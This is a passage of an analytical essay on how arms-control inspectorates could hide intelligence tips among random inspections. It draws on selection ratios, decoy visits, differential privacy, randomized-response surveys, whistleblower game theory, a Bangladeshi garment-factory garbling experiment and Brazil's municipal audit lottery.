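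*Equipment.* Those technicians were needed for ground-penetrating radar, which finds buried objects. A host that sees inspectors unload it can guess that they expect to find something underground. The inspectorate may not be able to take such equipment everywhere routinely, since even UNMOVIC, which bought most of its own instruments, relied on member states for its radar.

*Rooms and records.* A narrow request, such as one for a single month's invoices, can suggest what tip prompted it. UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, in 1988. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tonnes. When it confronted the Iraqis, they said the rest had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots. The answer was absurd, and the exchange helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. But the question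 also gave Iraq reason to think that its suppliers had been talking.

UNSCOM and the nuclear inspectors eventually stopped revealing everything they knew, to make it harder for Iraq to tailor its answers. Inspectors can also ask for more than they need, such as a whole year's invoices or every storage building on the site. A broader request reveals less about the tip, but it takes longer to carry out and the host may refuse it.

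A random draw gives no protection if the state can listen to the inspectors' discussions, as Iraq did by bugging their hotel rooms and offices and placing spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad office.

A first visit is often inconclusive, but a follow-up soon afterwards is much harder to attribute to chance. If a plant has a 3.2 per cent chance of being randomly selected each year, the probability of random visits in two successive years is about 1 in 1,000. The OPCW's method makes quick repeats rarer, so the true figure is usually lower.

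A second visit looks less suspicious if the first produced an ordinary reason for it, such as a missing record or an error in the declaration. The inspectors can then truthfully say they have come back to clear up the problem. If they return after finding nothing, the state will wonder what they have learned elsewhere.

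## How could tips be mixed into a random draw, and at what cost?

An inspectorate can lower the selection ratio by making a visit less certain when it has a tip, which delays its response, or by making visits more common when it has none, which requires more inspections. Every design for hiding tips in a random draw involves delay, extra inspections, or both.

### Better odds instead of a certain visit

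A chemical plant might have a 3 per cent chance of selection each year. If a tip makes a visit certain, a visit is about 33 times as likely with a tip as without one, and it raises a 5 per cent suspicion of a tip to 64 per cent. If the inspectorate instead leaves the plant in the draw and triples its chance to 9 per cent, the ratio falls to 3, and a visit raises the same suspicion to just under 14 per cent.

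The drawback is delay. If the plant has a 9 per cent chance of being drawn each year, inspectors will take about 11 years on average to reach it, with only a 38 per cent chance of getting there within five. Many tips will be out of date by then. If there is also an even chance each year that the state moves the forbidden production line, inspectors have only about a 17 per cent chance of arriving before it is moved.

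An inspectorate can choose how much suspicion it is willing to arouse. If the base rate is *b*, the state's starting suspicion is *p*, and the highest acceptable suspicion after a visit is *s*, the most it can raise the plant's chance to is

*b* × [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *p*)/*p*]

With a base rate of 3 per cent and a starting suspicion of 5 per cent, this gives:

| Suspicion after a visit | Selection ratio | Plant's yearly chance with a tip | Average wait |
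|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 14% | 3 | 9% | 11 years |
| 25% | 6 | 19% | 5 years |
| 50% | 19 | 57% | Under 2 years |
| 64% | 33 | 100% | Next draw |

The other plants lose very little. In a programme of 120 visits a year, raising one plant's chance of a visit by 6 percentage points takes 0.06 of a visit from all the others combined. But the inspectorate should return the plant to its normal weight once inspectors have been there. If the higher weight stays and the plant is drawn again the next year, the two ratios multiply to 9 and the state's suspicion reaches 32 per cent.

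### Waiting for the site's turn

The inspectorate could also leave the odds unchanged and wait for the draw to select the site. A visit is then as likely with a tip as without one, so the ratio is 1 and the choice of site reveals nothing about whether there was a tip. At a plant with a 3 per cent chance of a visit each year, the average wait is 33 years, and at a plant in the OPCW's lowest pool it could be 160. At a nuclear plant that inspectors visit once a year, the average wait is about six months if the tip arrives at a random moment.

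Under this design, inspectors can still use the tip to decide what to look at when they arrive. Waiting works for evidence that lasts, such as uranium dust in a building or a false entry in the accounts, but not for something brief, such as a delivery due on a particular day.

### Decoys

Inspectors with a tip about one small solvent plant could also visit nine similar plants in the same few months. An onlooker would then struggle to tell which visit the tip prompted, but the violating state might not. If all ten plants are on its territory and it knows that the other nine have nothing to hide, it can infer that any genuine tip was about the tenth.

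Decoys in other countries work better, because the violator doesn't know what those governments are hiding and the tip might have been about one of them. They work better still if the inspectorate also visits groups of similar plants when it has no tip. Suppose there are 300 such plants in the world, and every year the inspectorate visits one group of ten, usually chosen by lot. This adds about 3 percentage points to each plant's base rate. If a tip always led to a visit, that visit would then have a ratio of 16 rather than 33, and a 5 per cent suspicion would rise to 46 per cent instead of 64. With five separate groups a year, it would rise to about 21 per cent, but this would require 50 inspections a year.

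Decoys therefore enlarge the random programme for one kind of plant, which is economical if the inspectorate can guess which kind its tips will be about. Inspectors also have to do the same things at every plant they visit. If they ask to see the storage building at only one of the ten plants, the other nine visits no longer hide which plant the tip was about.

### More inspections for everyone

A larger programme can provide cover and a prompt visit at once. If every plant has a 30 per cent chance of a visit each year, and a tip raises that to 90 per cent, the ratio is still 3. The table compares programmes with that ratio for 4,000 plants and a starting suspicion of 5 per cent:

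| Yearly chance without a tip | Yearly chance with a tip | Average wait | Suspicion after a visit | Suspicion after a year with no visit | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 11 years | 14% | 4.7% | 120 |
| 10% | 30% | 3.3 years | 14% | 3.9% | 400 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.3 years | 14% | 1.7% | 1,000 |
| 30% | 90% | 1.1 years | 14% | 0.7% | 1,200 |

The last row requires ten times as many inspections as the first. The first row is close to what the OPCW does now, and the last is far beyond its budget.

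Secrecy need not justify the whole cost of a higher base rate, because the extra inspections also reach more plants. At a 30 per cent base rate, a plant has an 83 per cent chance of at least one visit in five years even without a tip, compared with 14 per cent at a 3 per cent base rate. The inspectorate could instead use its present 120 visits to inspect 400 plants at a 30 per cent rate, but the other 3,600 would get no visits, and a violator would know to operate at one of those.

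A bigger programme also makes the absence of a visit more informative. In the last row, inspectors stay away 70 per cent of the time when they have no tip and 10 per cent of the time when they have one, so a year without a visit cuts the odds of a tip by a factor of seven. This puts no source in danger, but the violator can infer that its secret is probably safe and might expand the forbidden work. If the chance of a visit is 3 per cent without a tip and 9 per cent with one, the violator learns almost nothing from a year without a visit.

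### A public reason instead of chance

An inspectorate may also be able to explain a visit by pointing to something everybody can see, such as an odd figure in a declaration. Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026), in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, model somebody who receives a secret message as well as public information, and who may act only in ways that the public information alone could justify. Outsiders don't know exactly what she wants, so she has some latitude.

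They find that when the public information points in one direction, a secret message may strengthen or soften her response but can never reverse it. She can then learn from the message, at most, whether the truth lies above or below some cutoff. An inspectorate could therefore use a tip to turn a brief check into a full inspection if the plant's record was already mildly worrying, but it could not justify any extra attention to a plant with a reassuring record.

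Their standard is lenient because it requires only that an innocent explanation exist. A violator that thinks in probabilities will also consider how likely the explanation is. The explanation must also be true. Cheng and colleagues cite Martha Stewart, who sold her shares in ImClone shortly before bad news about the company came out. She said she had an earlier agreement to sell if the price fell below 60 dollars. That would have been a good reason, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that she had made it up. An inspectorate that wants to rely on public reasons should therefore write down its rules for acting on them before any tip arrives.

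### The same ratio in surveys and databases

Statisticians faced a similar problem when asking people embarrassing questions. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed using chance to hide each person's true answer. Everyone in a survey belongs to group A or group B and would rather not say which. Each person spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. It lands on A with probability *p* and on B otherwise, and the person says only whether it landed on their own group.

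If *p* is 75 per cent, members of A say yes 75 per cent of the time and members of B 25 per cent of the time. A member of A is three times as likely to say yes as a member of B, so the interviewer learns only a little about each person. These are the same chances as in the third row of the last table, where a visit corresponds to a yes and a tip to membership of A.

Warner also calculated how much larger a sample the method needs. To estimate the share of people in group A with a standard error of 5 percentage points, when the true share is a half, an interviewer needs about 100 truthful answers to a direct question or about 400 answers with the pointer. The larger sample is worthwhile in a survey, because the interviewer wants only the overall share and the noise averages out over many people. But an inspectorate wants to reach one particular plant, and no number of visits to other plants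 makes up for missing it.

Differential privacy applies the same reasoning to databases. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes it as a promise that any result will be essentially as likely whether or not a particular person's data are included. In the strictest version, adding or removing one person's record cannot change the probability of any set of results by more than a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate results.

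For inspections, the record is the tip and the result is a visit or its absence. The limit applies to both, and this separates programmes that look alike if one considers only visits:

| Yearly chance without and with a tip | Largest factor for a visit | Largest factor for no visit | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 9% | 3 | 1.07 | 1.1 |
| 25% and 75% | 3 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 30% and 90% | 3 | 7 | 1.9 |

If the inspectorate wants neither factor to exceed 3, a 75 per cent chance of a visit after a tip requires a base rate of at least 25 per cent. Doubling the base rate to 50 per cent raises the highest permissible chance only to 83 per cent.

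A limit on the ratio is attractive mainly because the inspectorate needn't know what the state already believes. A ratio of 3 raises a 5 per cent suspicion to 14 per cent and a 20 per cent suspicion to 43 per cent. The inspectorate can't choose the starting point, but it can promise an intelligence service that no single draw will multiply the odds by more than three. The protection weakens with repeated draws because their ratios multiply. Dwork and Roth warn that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever the method.

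Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, apply differential privacy to a problem very close to inspections. An auditor receives confidential reports about several organisations and repeatedly chooses one to audit. The organisations see the whole sequence of audits and try to work out whether a particular employee reported them. Richter and Kusner guarantee that one report changes the probability of any pattern of audits by at most δ. Watching the audits can then improve an organisation's chance of guessing correctly by at most half of δ.

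The obvious method is to audit at random most of the time and otherwise audit the organisation with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this can never beat purely random auditing by more than δ. With 100 organisations and a δ of 6 percentage points, the auditor would audit the most-reported one at most 7 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance.

Their better method keeps a running count of reports about each organisation, adds random noise to the counts, and audits the organisation with the highest noisy total. If one organisation has far more reports than any other, the noise rarely changes which one is audited. In simulations this method did much better than the simple one. It would help an inspectorate with dozens of independent tips about the same plant, but not one with a single tip, because under the guarantee, one report can change the chance of an audit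 by at most δ.

This kind of guarantee also works poorly when inspections are rare. An increase in the chance of inspection from 1 to 7 per cent is only 6 percentage points, but it's a selection ratio of 7, so a visit would raise a 5 per cent suspicion to 27 per cent. The guarantee limits how often the organisation guesses right on average, but a source has more reason to care about what the organisation will believe when the auditors arrive.

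### Why an inspector who always responds hears less

In all these designs, the tip has already reached the inspectorate, but whether a tip arrives may depend on how the inspectorate has treated earlier ones. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this with three players. An official may take bribes. A monitor, perhaps a subordinate, sees whether he does and can accuse him. An agency, which does not observe the official directly, decides whether to intervene.

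The agency first commits to intervening with probability σ₁ if the monitor accuses the official and σ₀ if she doesn't. The official then threatens the monitor with a certain amount of retaliation if the agency intervenes. He never learns what she told the agency, so he can react only to the intervention.

Suppose the agency always intervenes after an accusation and never without one. The official threatens to ruin the monitor if anybody investigates him. She keeps quiet, so no investigation comes and he never has to carry out the threat. The agency receives no complaints and can't tell whether officials are honest or monitors are afraid.

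If the agency sometimes intervenes without an accusation, the official has to punish even a monitor who stayed silent, and punishing people is a burden to him. The threat also has to be harsher to work, because silence no longer keeps the monitor safe.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with invented payoffs. The official gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if the agency intervenes while he is corrupt. Retaliation of size *r* costs the monitor *r* and the official 20*r*. The monitor gains 4 from an intervention against a corrupt official if she accused him, and 1 if she didn't. She therefore accuses him if

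σ₁(4 − *r*) ≥ σ₀(1 − *r*)

Let λ be the ratio σ₁/σ₀. The official needs retaliation *r* of (4λ − 1)/(λ − 1) to silence her, and silencing her is worthwhile for him only if 10λ is greater than 10 + 20*r*. Together, these conditions give a threshold for λ of about 9.7, above which he silences her and below which he tolerates the accusation.

The agency also has to make corruption unprofitable, which requires σ₁, the rate at which it intervenes after an accusation, to be at least 5/10. The policy that works with the fewest interventions is to intervene after half of all accusations and in about 5 per cent of the other cases. The official then stays honest, and nobody retaliates. If the agency responded to every accusation instead, it would have to intervene in 10 per cent of the other cases to keep the same ratio between the two rates.

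A ratio of 9.7 is poor cover by the standards of the earlier tables, since it would raise a 5 per cent suspicion to about 34 per cent. It's enough here only because the official loses so much by retaliating. If retaliation of size *r* lost him 2*r* instead of 20*r*, the ratio would have to fall to about 2.3, and the agency would have to intervene in 22 per cent of the cases where no one had made an accusation. Arms control may be closer to the second case, since a government can question forty employees without losing much.

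The model doesn't fit arms control exactly. A violator can't punish a foreign intelligence service the way an official can punish a subordinate, although it can punish the service's source. But the service, like the monitor, considers what an intervention would reveal before deciding whether to speak. If an inspectorate rushes to every suspect site, the services may withhold their best tips.

The model implies that an agency should find a ratio between its two intervention rates, with and without a complaint, that is low enough for monitors to start complaining, then raise both rates in proportion. While the ratio stays the same, a monitor's decision to complain changes only if the official's conduct changes. Suppose an agency intervenes in 10 per cent of cases with a complaint and 2 per cent of those without, and 30 per cent of monitors complain. If it triples both rates and complaints fall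 to 18 per cent, at least 12 per cent of officials must have stopped taking bribes.

An inspectorate that followed this advice would move down the table of programmes with a ratio of 3, raising the chances of inspection from 3 and 9 per cent towards 30 and 90 per cent. It would start with slow responses that intelligence services could accept, and add inspections as its budget grew.

In the model, extra cover can also do harm. Interventions without an accusation burden honest officials and can make honesty less worthwhile. Cover protects malicious accusers as well as truthful ones, so a hostile state could more safely use a false accusation to have an innocent rival inspected. An agency that visibly ignores half of its accusations also looks as if it is protecting the guilty.

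Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest avoiding that embarrassment by randomizing the message before the agency receives it. The monitor privately picks one of two lotteries, depending on whether they want to make an accusation. One produces the instruction "intervene" with probability σ₁ and the other with probability σ₀. The agency sees only the result and always obeys it. It never knows whether it's acting on an accusation, so nobody inside it can leak that. It can still work out how many monitors made accusations from the overall share of interventions. Intelligence services could in principle send tips to an inspectorate this way, but the inspectors wouldn't know what to look for.

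*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019), the version published five years later, keeps the main conclusion that a successful policy must garble the information it is based on.

### When to use a secret and when to sit on it

A service with a lasting source, such as a satellite or a well-placed official, must repeatedly decide how much of its information to use. Game theorists began to study this problem for arms control. Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked on the dynamics of arms-control negotiations, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). They presented their results in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The reports were finally published as a book in 1995. In a review of that book, titled *Repeated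 Games with Incomplete Information*, Sorin recalls that the reports had been hard to obtain, although other researchers often cited them.

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out the standard examples. A coin toss decides whether two players will play game A or game B in every round, and only one of them learns which. In each round the informed player chooses Top or Bottom while the other chooses Left or Right, and then both see the choices. The informed player wins 1 from the opponent if the choices are Top and Left in game A, or Bottom and Right in game B. Otherwise neither player wins anything.

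If the informed player simply uses the information, she plays Top in game A and Bottom in game B. In the first round the opponent has to guess, so she wins half the time. But he learns from her choice which game it is. If she played Top, he plays Right in every later round, and she wins none of them.

If she ignores the information and tosses a coin in every round, he learns nothing. Whatever he does, she wins an average of 1/4 a round:

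| Rounds | Expected total from using the information at once | Expected total from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 25 |

She can do slightly better in a game of known length by ignoring the information until the last round and using it then. But in a long game no strategy can average much more than 1/4. Renault gives a general bound on the advantage, which in this example is 1/√*T* a round over *T* rounds, or at most 0.1 a round over 100 rounds.

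Using information is sometimes better than ignoring it. In another of the examples, the informed player can avoid every loss by using all she knows, and the opponent can't hurt her with what he learns. A tip from a source who has already left the country safely may be like this, in which case the service can let inspectors act on it openly.

Partial use pays in a third example, in which both extremes earn nothing in the long run:

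| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game B, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the opponent knows it's game A, he plays Middle and loses nothing. If he knows it's game B, he plays Left. If he doesn't know which game it is, he plays Right, where her gains in one game cancel her losses in the other.

Her best strategy is to choose a row at random at the start, with odds that depend on the game, and play it every round. She picks Top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B. When the opponent sees Top, his estimate of the probability that they are playing game A rises from 50 to 75 per cent and stays there. He then loses an average of 3 a round if he plays Left, and 1 if he plays Middle or Right. She therefore earns 1 a round forever, whereas she would have earned zero by telling him either everything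 or nothing.

Top is three times as likely in game A as in game B. The ratio matches that of Warner's pointer by coincidence, but both use the same method, a random choice that depends only partly on the secret.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the condition under which using the information helps. Let *u*(*p*) be the informed player's best payoff per round if she ignores her information and her opponent believes with probability *p* that the game is A. By partly using the information, she can split his belief into several possible beliefs that average to *p*, and she gets the average of *u* over them. If some split gives her more than *u*(*p*), partial or full use is better than none. In the third example, *u* is 0 at a belief of 50 per cent and 1 at both 25 and 75 per cent, so she gains by splitting. In the game worth 1/4 a round, *u*(*p*) is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50 per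 cent, so any split lowers her average payoff.

For an intelligence service, the length of the game probably matters most. A defector who knows a single address provides tips for only one round, so holding back gains nothing unless he has colleagues still in place. A satellite that will produce tips for ten years makes the game a long one. The theorem assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss and that the rounds never end. But an inspection that exposes a forbidden weapons programme might end the game with a win, and it could then be right to lose a good source for it.

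### Weighting by the square root of suspicion

An inspectorate that raises a suspect plant's weight in a random draw, without making its selection certain, doesn't always give up efficiency for secrecy. Press shows this for airport screening in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. He assumes that one person in a large population is a criminal and that security staff have accurate estimates of how likely each person is to be the one. They choose people for a closer search by weighted random draw and keep no record of whom they have already searched.

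If person *i* is the criminal with probability *pᵢ* and staff pick that person with probability *qᵢ* each time, the average number of searches needed is the sum of *pᵢ*/*qᵢ* over everyone. If staff pick everyone with equal probability, this average equals the number of people. Picking people in proportion to suspicion gives the same average, because staff keep searching the same innocent people. The average is lowest when *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*, so people who are 16 times as likely to be terrorists should get only four times as many searches (*Researcher proposes statistical method to enhance airport secondary security screenings*, 2009).

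Suppose that one of 100 plants is breaking the rules and that ten of them are each 16 times as suspicious as any of the other 90:

| How inspectors choose | Average visits until they find the violator |
|---|---|
| Equal chances | 100 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 100 |
| By the square root of suspicion | 68 |
| Down a list, most suspicious first, no repeats | 24 |

The last row gives the main objection to using the rule for inspections. An inspectorate keeps records and can avoid visiting the same plant twice, so working through a list would be much better than any draw. This advantage shrinks if inspectors often fail to recognise a violation, because they then have to return to plants they have already visited. Press finds that the square-root rule comes closer to the best possible search as recognition gets worse. The rule also sends inspectors more often to places where violations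 are hard to spot. If they are a quarter as likely to recognise a violation at one plant as at another equally suspicious one, the rule sends them there twice as often.

Where the rule applies, it gives an inspectorate a reason, apart from protecting sources, to use moderate weights. A tip that made a plant 16 times as suspicious would make a visit about four times as likely. A state that had put the chance of a tip at 5 per cent would raise it to 17 per cent after a visit. If the plant's chance of a visit without the tip were 3 per cent a year, it would still wait about eight years on average with the tip.

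The square roots in the OPCW's formula apply to each country's totals, not to individual plants. If the OPCW added tips to its plant scores, following Press's rule would require taking the square root for each plant as well.

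## Has hiding reports among routine or random checks worked elsewhere?

A worker who reports an unsafe machine may lose her job if her employer finds out, and a visit from the labour inspector a week later is a strong clue. International rules have therefore required labour inspectors since the 1950s to conceal when a complaint has prompted a visit. Economists have also found that complaints rose sharply when chance gave people cover, both among garment workers in Bangladesh and in Brazilian towns selected for audit by lottery. These studies provide much less evidence on whether cover also protects an informant from somebody determined to identify them.

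### Labour inspectors' duty of silence

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* in 1947. Article 15(c) requires inspectors to keep the source of any complaint "absolutely confidential" and to give the employer "no intimation" that a complaint led to the visit. By May 2016, 145 states had ratified the Convention, though their national laws may make exceptions to this article.

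The second duty is unusual. As Richter and Kusner point out, laws that protect whistleblowers, such as the European Union's 2019 directive, typically keep the reporting channel confidential. They offer no guarantee about what an organisation can infer from what the auditor does next. Article 15(c) does cover the visit itself, but it controls only what inspectors reveal, so an employer can still draw conclusions from their arrival.

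A complainant's safety depends on the share of visits that are unrelated to complaints. Suppose an inspectorate makes 1,000 visits a year, 900 of them because of complaints. An employer that knows only these figures should put the chance that a complaint prompted its own visit at 90 per cent, however discreet the inspector is. The inspectorate would have to make 900 planned visits, instead of 100, to lower that chance to 50 per cent, and 2,700 to lower it to 25 per cent. An employer that has just refused to repair a machine should put the chance higher than the average employer would.

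The Convention sets no minimum number of planned visits. It requires enough inspectors, and inspections as frequent and thorough as the law's effective application demands. An inspectorate that is short of staff may well spend most of its time on complaints, since they point to places where something is probably wrong. But if most visits follow complaints, an employer who is inspected can guess that someone complained, so complainants lose their cover.

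Employers can also find some of the figures they need in official reports. The Convention requires each country to publish yearly statistics on the workplaces liable to inspection and the visits made, which together give the average chance of a visit, but countries don't have to separate complaint visits from planned ones. Leaving out this split makes an employer's calculation harder, but also keeps trade unions from checking whether there are enough planned visits to protect their members.

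On arrival, inspectors must tell the employer they are there, unless they think this would harm their work. The Convention does not require them to say why they have come. If national rules do, inspectors need a true explanation that leaves out the complaint, such as a general check on safety and working hours. They then have to carry out that general check, because going straight to a single machine would all but tell the employer that someone had complained about it.

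Labour inspectors can hide a complaint within a routine visit more easily than chemical inspectors, who need the host's agreement to look beyond the declared plant. The ILO's non-binding *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) list safety, wages, working hours, harassment and social security contributions among the matters that inspectors oversee. A general visit can therefore cover almost any complaint without the inspector making an unusual request.

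The wide acceptance of Article 15(c) shows that many governments think complainants need this protection. It is not evidence that employers fail to guess.

### Garbled answers in a garment factory

In slides on their own research, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) cite a 2017 survey of 1,500 Bangladeshi garment workers. Twenty per cent had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1 per cent said that they had experienced it. Several people can witness the same incident, which could explain some of the gap, but its size also suggests that victims were afraid to speak.

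Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested whether cover would reduce that fear. Chassang is one of the two economists who developed the theory that an agency should garble its response to accusations. The team worked with a large clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated the workers. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers at two of its plants, outside working hours, and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

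About half of the workers, chosen at random, answered the questions directly. For the others, the survey system kept every "yes" but changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". The interviewers explained this beforehand, so that workers knew a recorded "yes" would not prove they had complained.

The researchers call this "hard garbling". In Warner's older method, respondents spin the pointer themselves, and a frightened person can ignore it and give the safe answer. If everybody does that, any yes is incriminating again. Hard garbling records some complaints even if nobody complains. An inspectorate would get the same protection only if it made random visits even in years when it had no tips.

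Garbling hides individual answers but not the total. If *R* is the share of answers recorded as yes, the share of workers who really said yes is

*r* = (*R* − 0.2) / 0.8

So if the system records 26 per cent of answers as yes, about 7.5 per cent of workers complained. The researchers used this correction to estimate how much garbling increased real complaints:

| Type of harassment | Complaints in the comparison group | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
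|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues (2025) give the same figures in a later abstract of the study, which was still unpublished.

The relative increases are so large partly because hardly anyone in the comparison group complained. It had about 400 workers, so 1.5 per cent is about six people. That group also received none of the study's other treatments. Among all the workers who answered directly, 1.9 per cent reported physical harassment, compared with 5.7 per cent of those with garbled answers, so reports tripled rather than quadrupled. Garbling very likely helped, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Based on the standard errors in the 2024 slides, the increase in reports of physical harassment could be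 anywhere from about 0.7 to 8 percentage points.

The study also tried two better-known ways of reassuring people. Some interviewers first chatted with the worker about family and hobbies, and some left out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither reliably increased reporting. Leaving out those questions may have added 2.8 percentage points to reports of physical harassment, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The friendly conversation may have made women more likely to report and men less likely, perhaps because all the interviewers were women.

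Restricting who may see a tip resembles leaving out the names, because both protect the source's identity. Garbling casts doubt on whether anyone complained at all, and in the factory it was the only measure that clearly worked. Intelligence services may weigh these risks differently from garment workers, but the result is a reason to think that confidentiality inside an inspectorate won't be enough to persuade them to share tips.

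### Did the workers respond to the chance or to the reassurance?

The explanation of garbling included a promise that reporting a problem was safe, and some workers may have responded to that promise without understanding the rest. In one of several checks for this, the researchers asked two questions to test whether workers had understood the method, and 8.8 per cent got at least one wrong. When the researchers counted every answer from those workers as a no, garbling still raised complaints by 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

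They also asked everyone, without garbling the answers, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The two groups were about equally likely to say yes. If the explanation had made people more trusting, the garbled group should have complained more about this as well.

False accusations are another possible explanation, since a worker who wants a supervisor's job could use the cover to damage him. If so, garbling should have had the most effect on workers with at least eight years of schooling, whom the factories consider for promotion. The researchers found no consistent pattern like this. An inspectorate faces a similar risk that governments will send false tips about rivals, but this finding is only weak evidence about that risk, because a false complaint in the survey could not get any particular supervisor investigated.

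Boudreau and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of the garbling from that of the reassurance. They suggest a further trial with the same wording in which the system guarantees only one yes in every 100 answers. That trial would also be useful to inspectorates, because the present experiment shows that a fairly generous amount of cover encourages people to speak, but not how little cover would be enough.

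The survey had what would be called a selection ratio of 5 for inspections, because a worker who complained was certain to have a yes on record and one who didn't had a one in five chance. Only about 23 per cent of the recorded complaints of physical harassment were real, so a supervisor who obtained the records and blamed everyone with a yes for complaining would have been wrong more than three times out of four.

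At an average OCPF, the ratio would be above 30 if inspectors acted on every tip. To bring it down to 5, the OPCW would have to visit a fifth of these plants each year, or about 890, compared with 137 in 2024. The biggest practical obstacle to copying the experiment is probably that an inspectorate has to send a team for each added inspection, whereas a computer can change a no to a yes automatically.

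The researchers also estimate that 25 per cent of production teams had at least one member who reported physical harassment, but only 14 per cent of those teams had a second. For sexual harassment the figures were 40 and 8 per cent. An inspectorate that required two complaints before acting would therefore miss most cases.

The experiment stopped before anyone acted on an individual complaint. Senior managers received only overall results, and the researchers assumed that workers imagined leaks but that none actually occurred. According to the 2024 slides, managers might respond to the extra cover in regular use by threatening harsher retaliation, and workers might start to falsely accuse supervisors.

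Garbling also limits what an organisation can fairly do with a complaint. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), an article on the experiment, suggests training or a more thorough yearly review for the supervisor, but not dismissal without further investigation. Inspections suit this kind of evidence rather well, because a visit does limited harm to an innocent plant and can establish whether the tip was true.

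### Complaints after Brazil's audit lottery

In Brazil, the federal audit office has used public lotteries to choose municipalities whose spending it will examine. According to J-PAL, a research network that studies anti-poverty programmes, a municipality had a 1.3 per cent chance of selection in a single lottery. Because the lotteries were frequent, its chance over a mayor's term ranged from 8.6 to 26.4 per cent, depending on the state. By 2015 the office had carried out 2,241 audits. Auditors compare the accounts with what the municipality spent, then publish their findings and pass them to the courts and the local media.

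Muço's *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* examines whether these audits encourage people to report wrongdoing. It combines the audit dates with daily records of complaints to the audit office from 2000 to 2012. For each municipality, it tracks whether anyone filed a complaint in each week from 24 weeks before an audit was announced to 24 weeks after, and compares each week with the one just before the announcement.

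This is an event study, which looks for a jump at a known date. Muço's model allows for lasting differences between municipalities, year-to-year changes in each state, and nationwide rises and falls in complaints from week to week. The lottery makes the comparison more convincing because the audit office did not choose municipalities on the basis of growing problems there. Muço also checked whether municipalities with earlier complaints were more likely to be drawn later, and reports that they were not.

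As soon as the office announced an audit, the chance that a municipality produced at least one complaint rose to three or four times its earlier average. Anonymous complaints rose as well. In a separate monthly calculation, the chance rose by about 4 percentage points during the three months after the announcement, so complaints must have been rare before it.

The increase was largest in the most corrupt municipalities. The monthly chance of a complaint rose by 5.2 percentage points in the most corrupt third and by 2.2 in the least corrupt third. Muço measured corruption from the audit reports, using the number of irregularities, the number of severe ones, the length of the report and the number of pictures in it. The pattern is what one would expect if people had known about wrongdoing and kept quiet, though political opponents of a corrupt mayor would also have had more to complain about.

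Muço considers several other explanations:

- Companies might have confessed in the hope of a smaller fine. An anonymous complaint could hardly earn one, though, and Brazil did not pass its anti-corruption law until 2013, after the data end.
- The audit might have reminded people of past corruption. Muço argues that complaints should then have jumped when the office published its report, whereas the main jump came with the announcement.
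- Rivals might have made malicious complaints to get rid of the mayor. This is harder to exclude, and anonymous complaints don't help, because a malicious accuser has as much reason to hide as an honest one. Muço suggests using the reasons people gave to pick out false complaints.

Muço gives two reasons why an audit might encourage honest people to come forward. The mayor can't blame an informant for an audit chosen by lottery, and a complaint is more likely to achieve something when auditors are already on their way. Both reasons apply from the announcement onwards, so the timing of the jump doesn't show which one explains it. Only the first is evidence that cover protects an inspectorate's sources, but the second suggests that informants speak more readily when they expect somebody to listen.

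The estimates may change, because they come from presentation slides and Muço still lists the study, now joint with Chassang, as work in progress.

Brazil's audits follow a different order from most proposals for covering a tip. The lottery picks the municipality first and the complaints come afterwards, so they cannot influence the choice, and the audit does not reveal whether anyone had complained. An inspectorate could copy this by drawing its sites and then asking intelligence services what they know about them. The OPCW, for example, gives at least five days' notice of a visit to an OCPF, and a service could pass on a tip during that time without making the choice of plant any more revealing.

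Such tips would help only with the few sites the draw had already picked (3 per cent a year), and the host would have the same five days to move whatever the tip was about.

### From informants to states

Both studies count complaints, and neither measures what the accused person concluded about their source. Complaints in Brazil could have risen even if mayors had correctly guessed who talked to the auditors in every case, at least until word of the retaliation spread. In Bangladesh, no supervisor saw the answers. The results therefore support the claim that informants speak more freely when they believe they have cover, but they do not show that this belief is correct when a government with its own intelligence service tries to find the source.

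A government has many more ways to find an informant than a supervisor or a mayor does. It can search telephone records, set traps for a suspect and employ professional spy-catchers. Cover that satisfies a garment worker may therefore be far too weak for an agent informing on a government.

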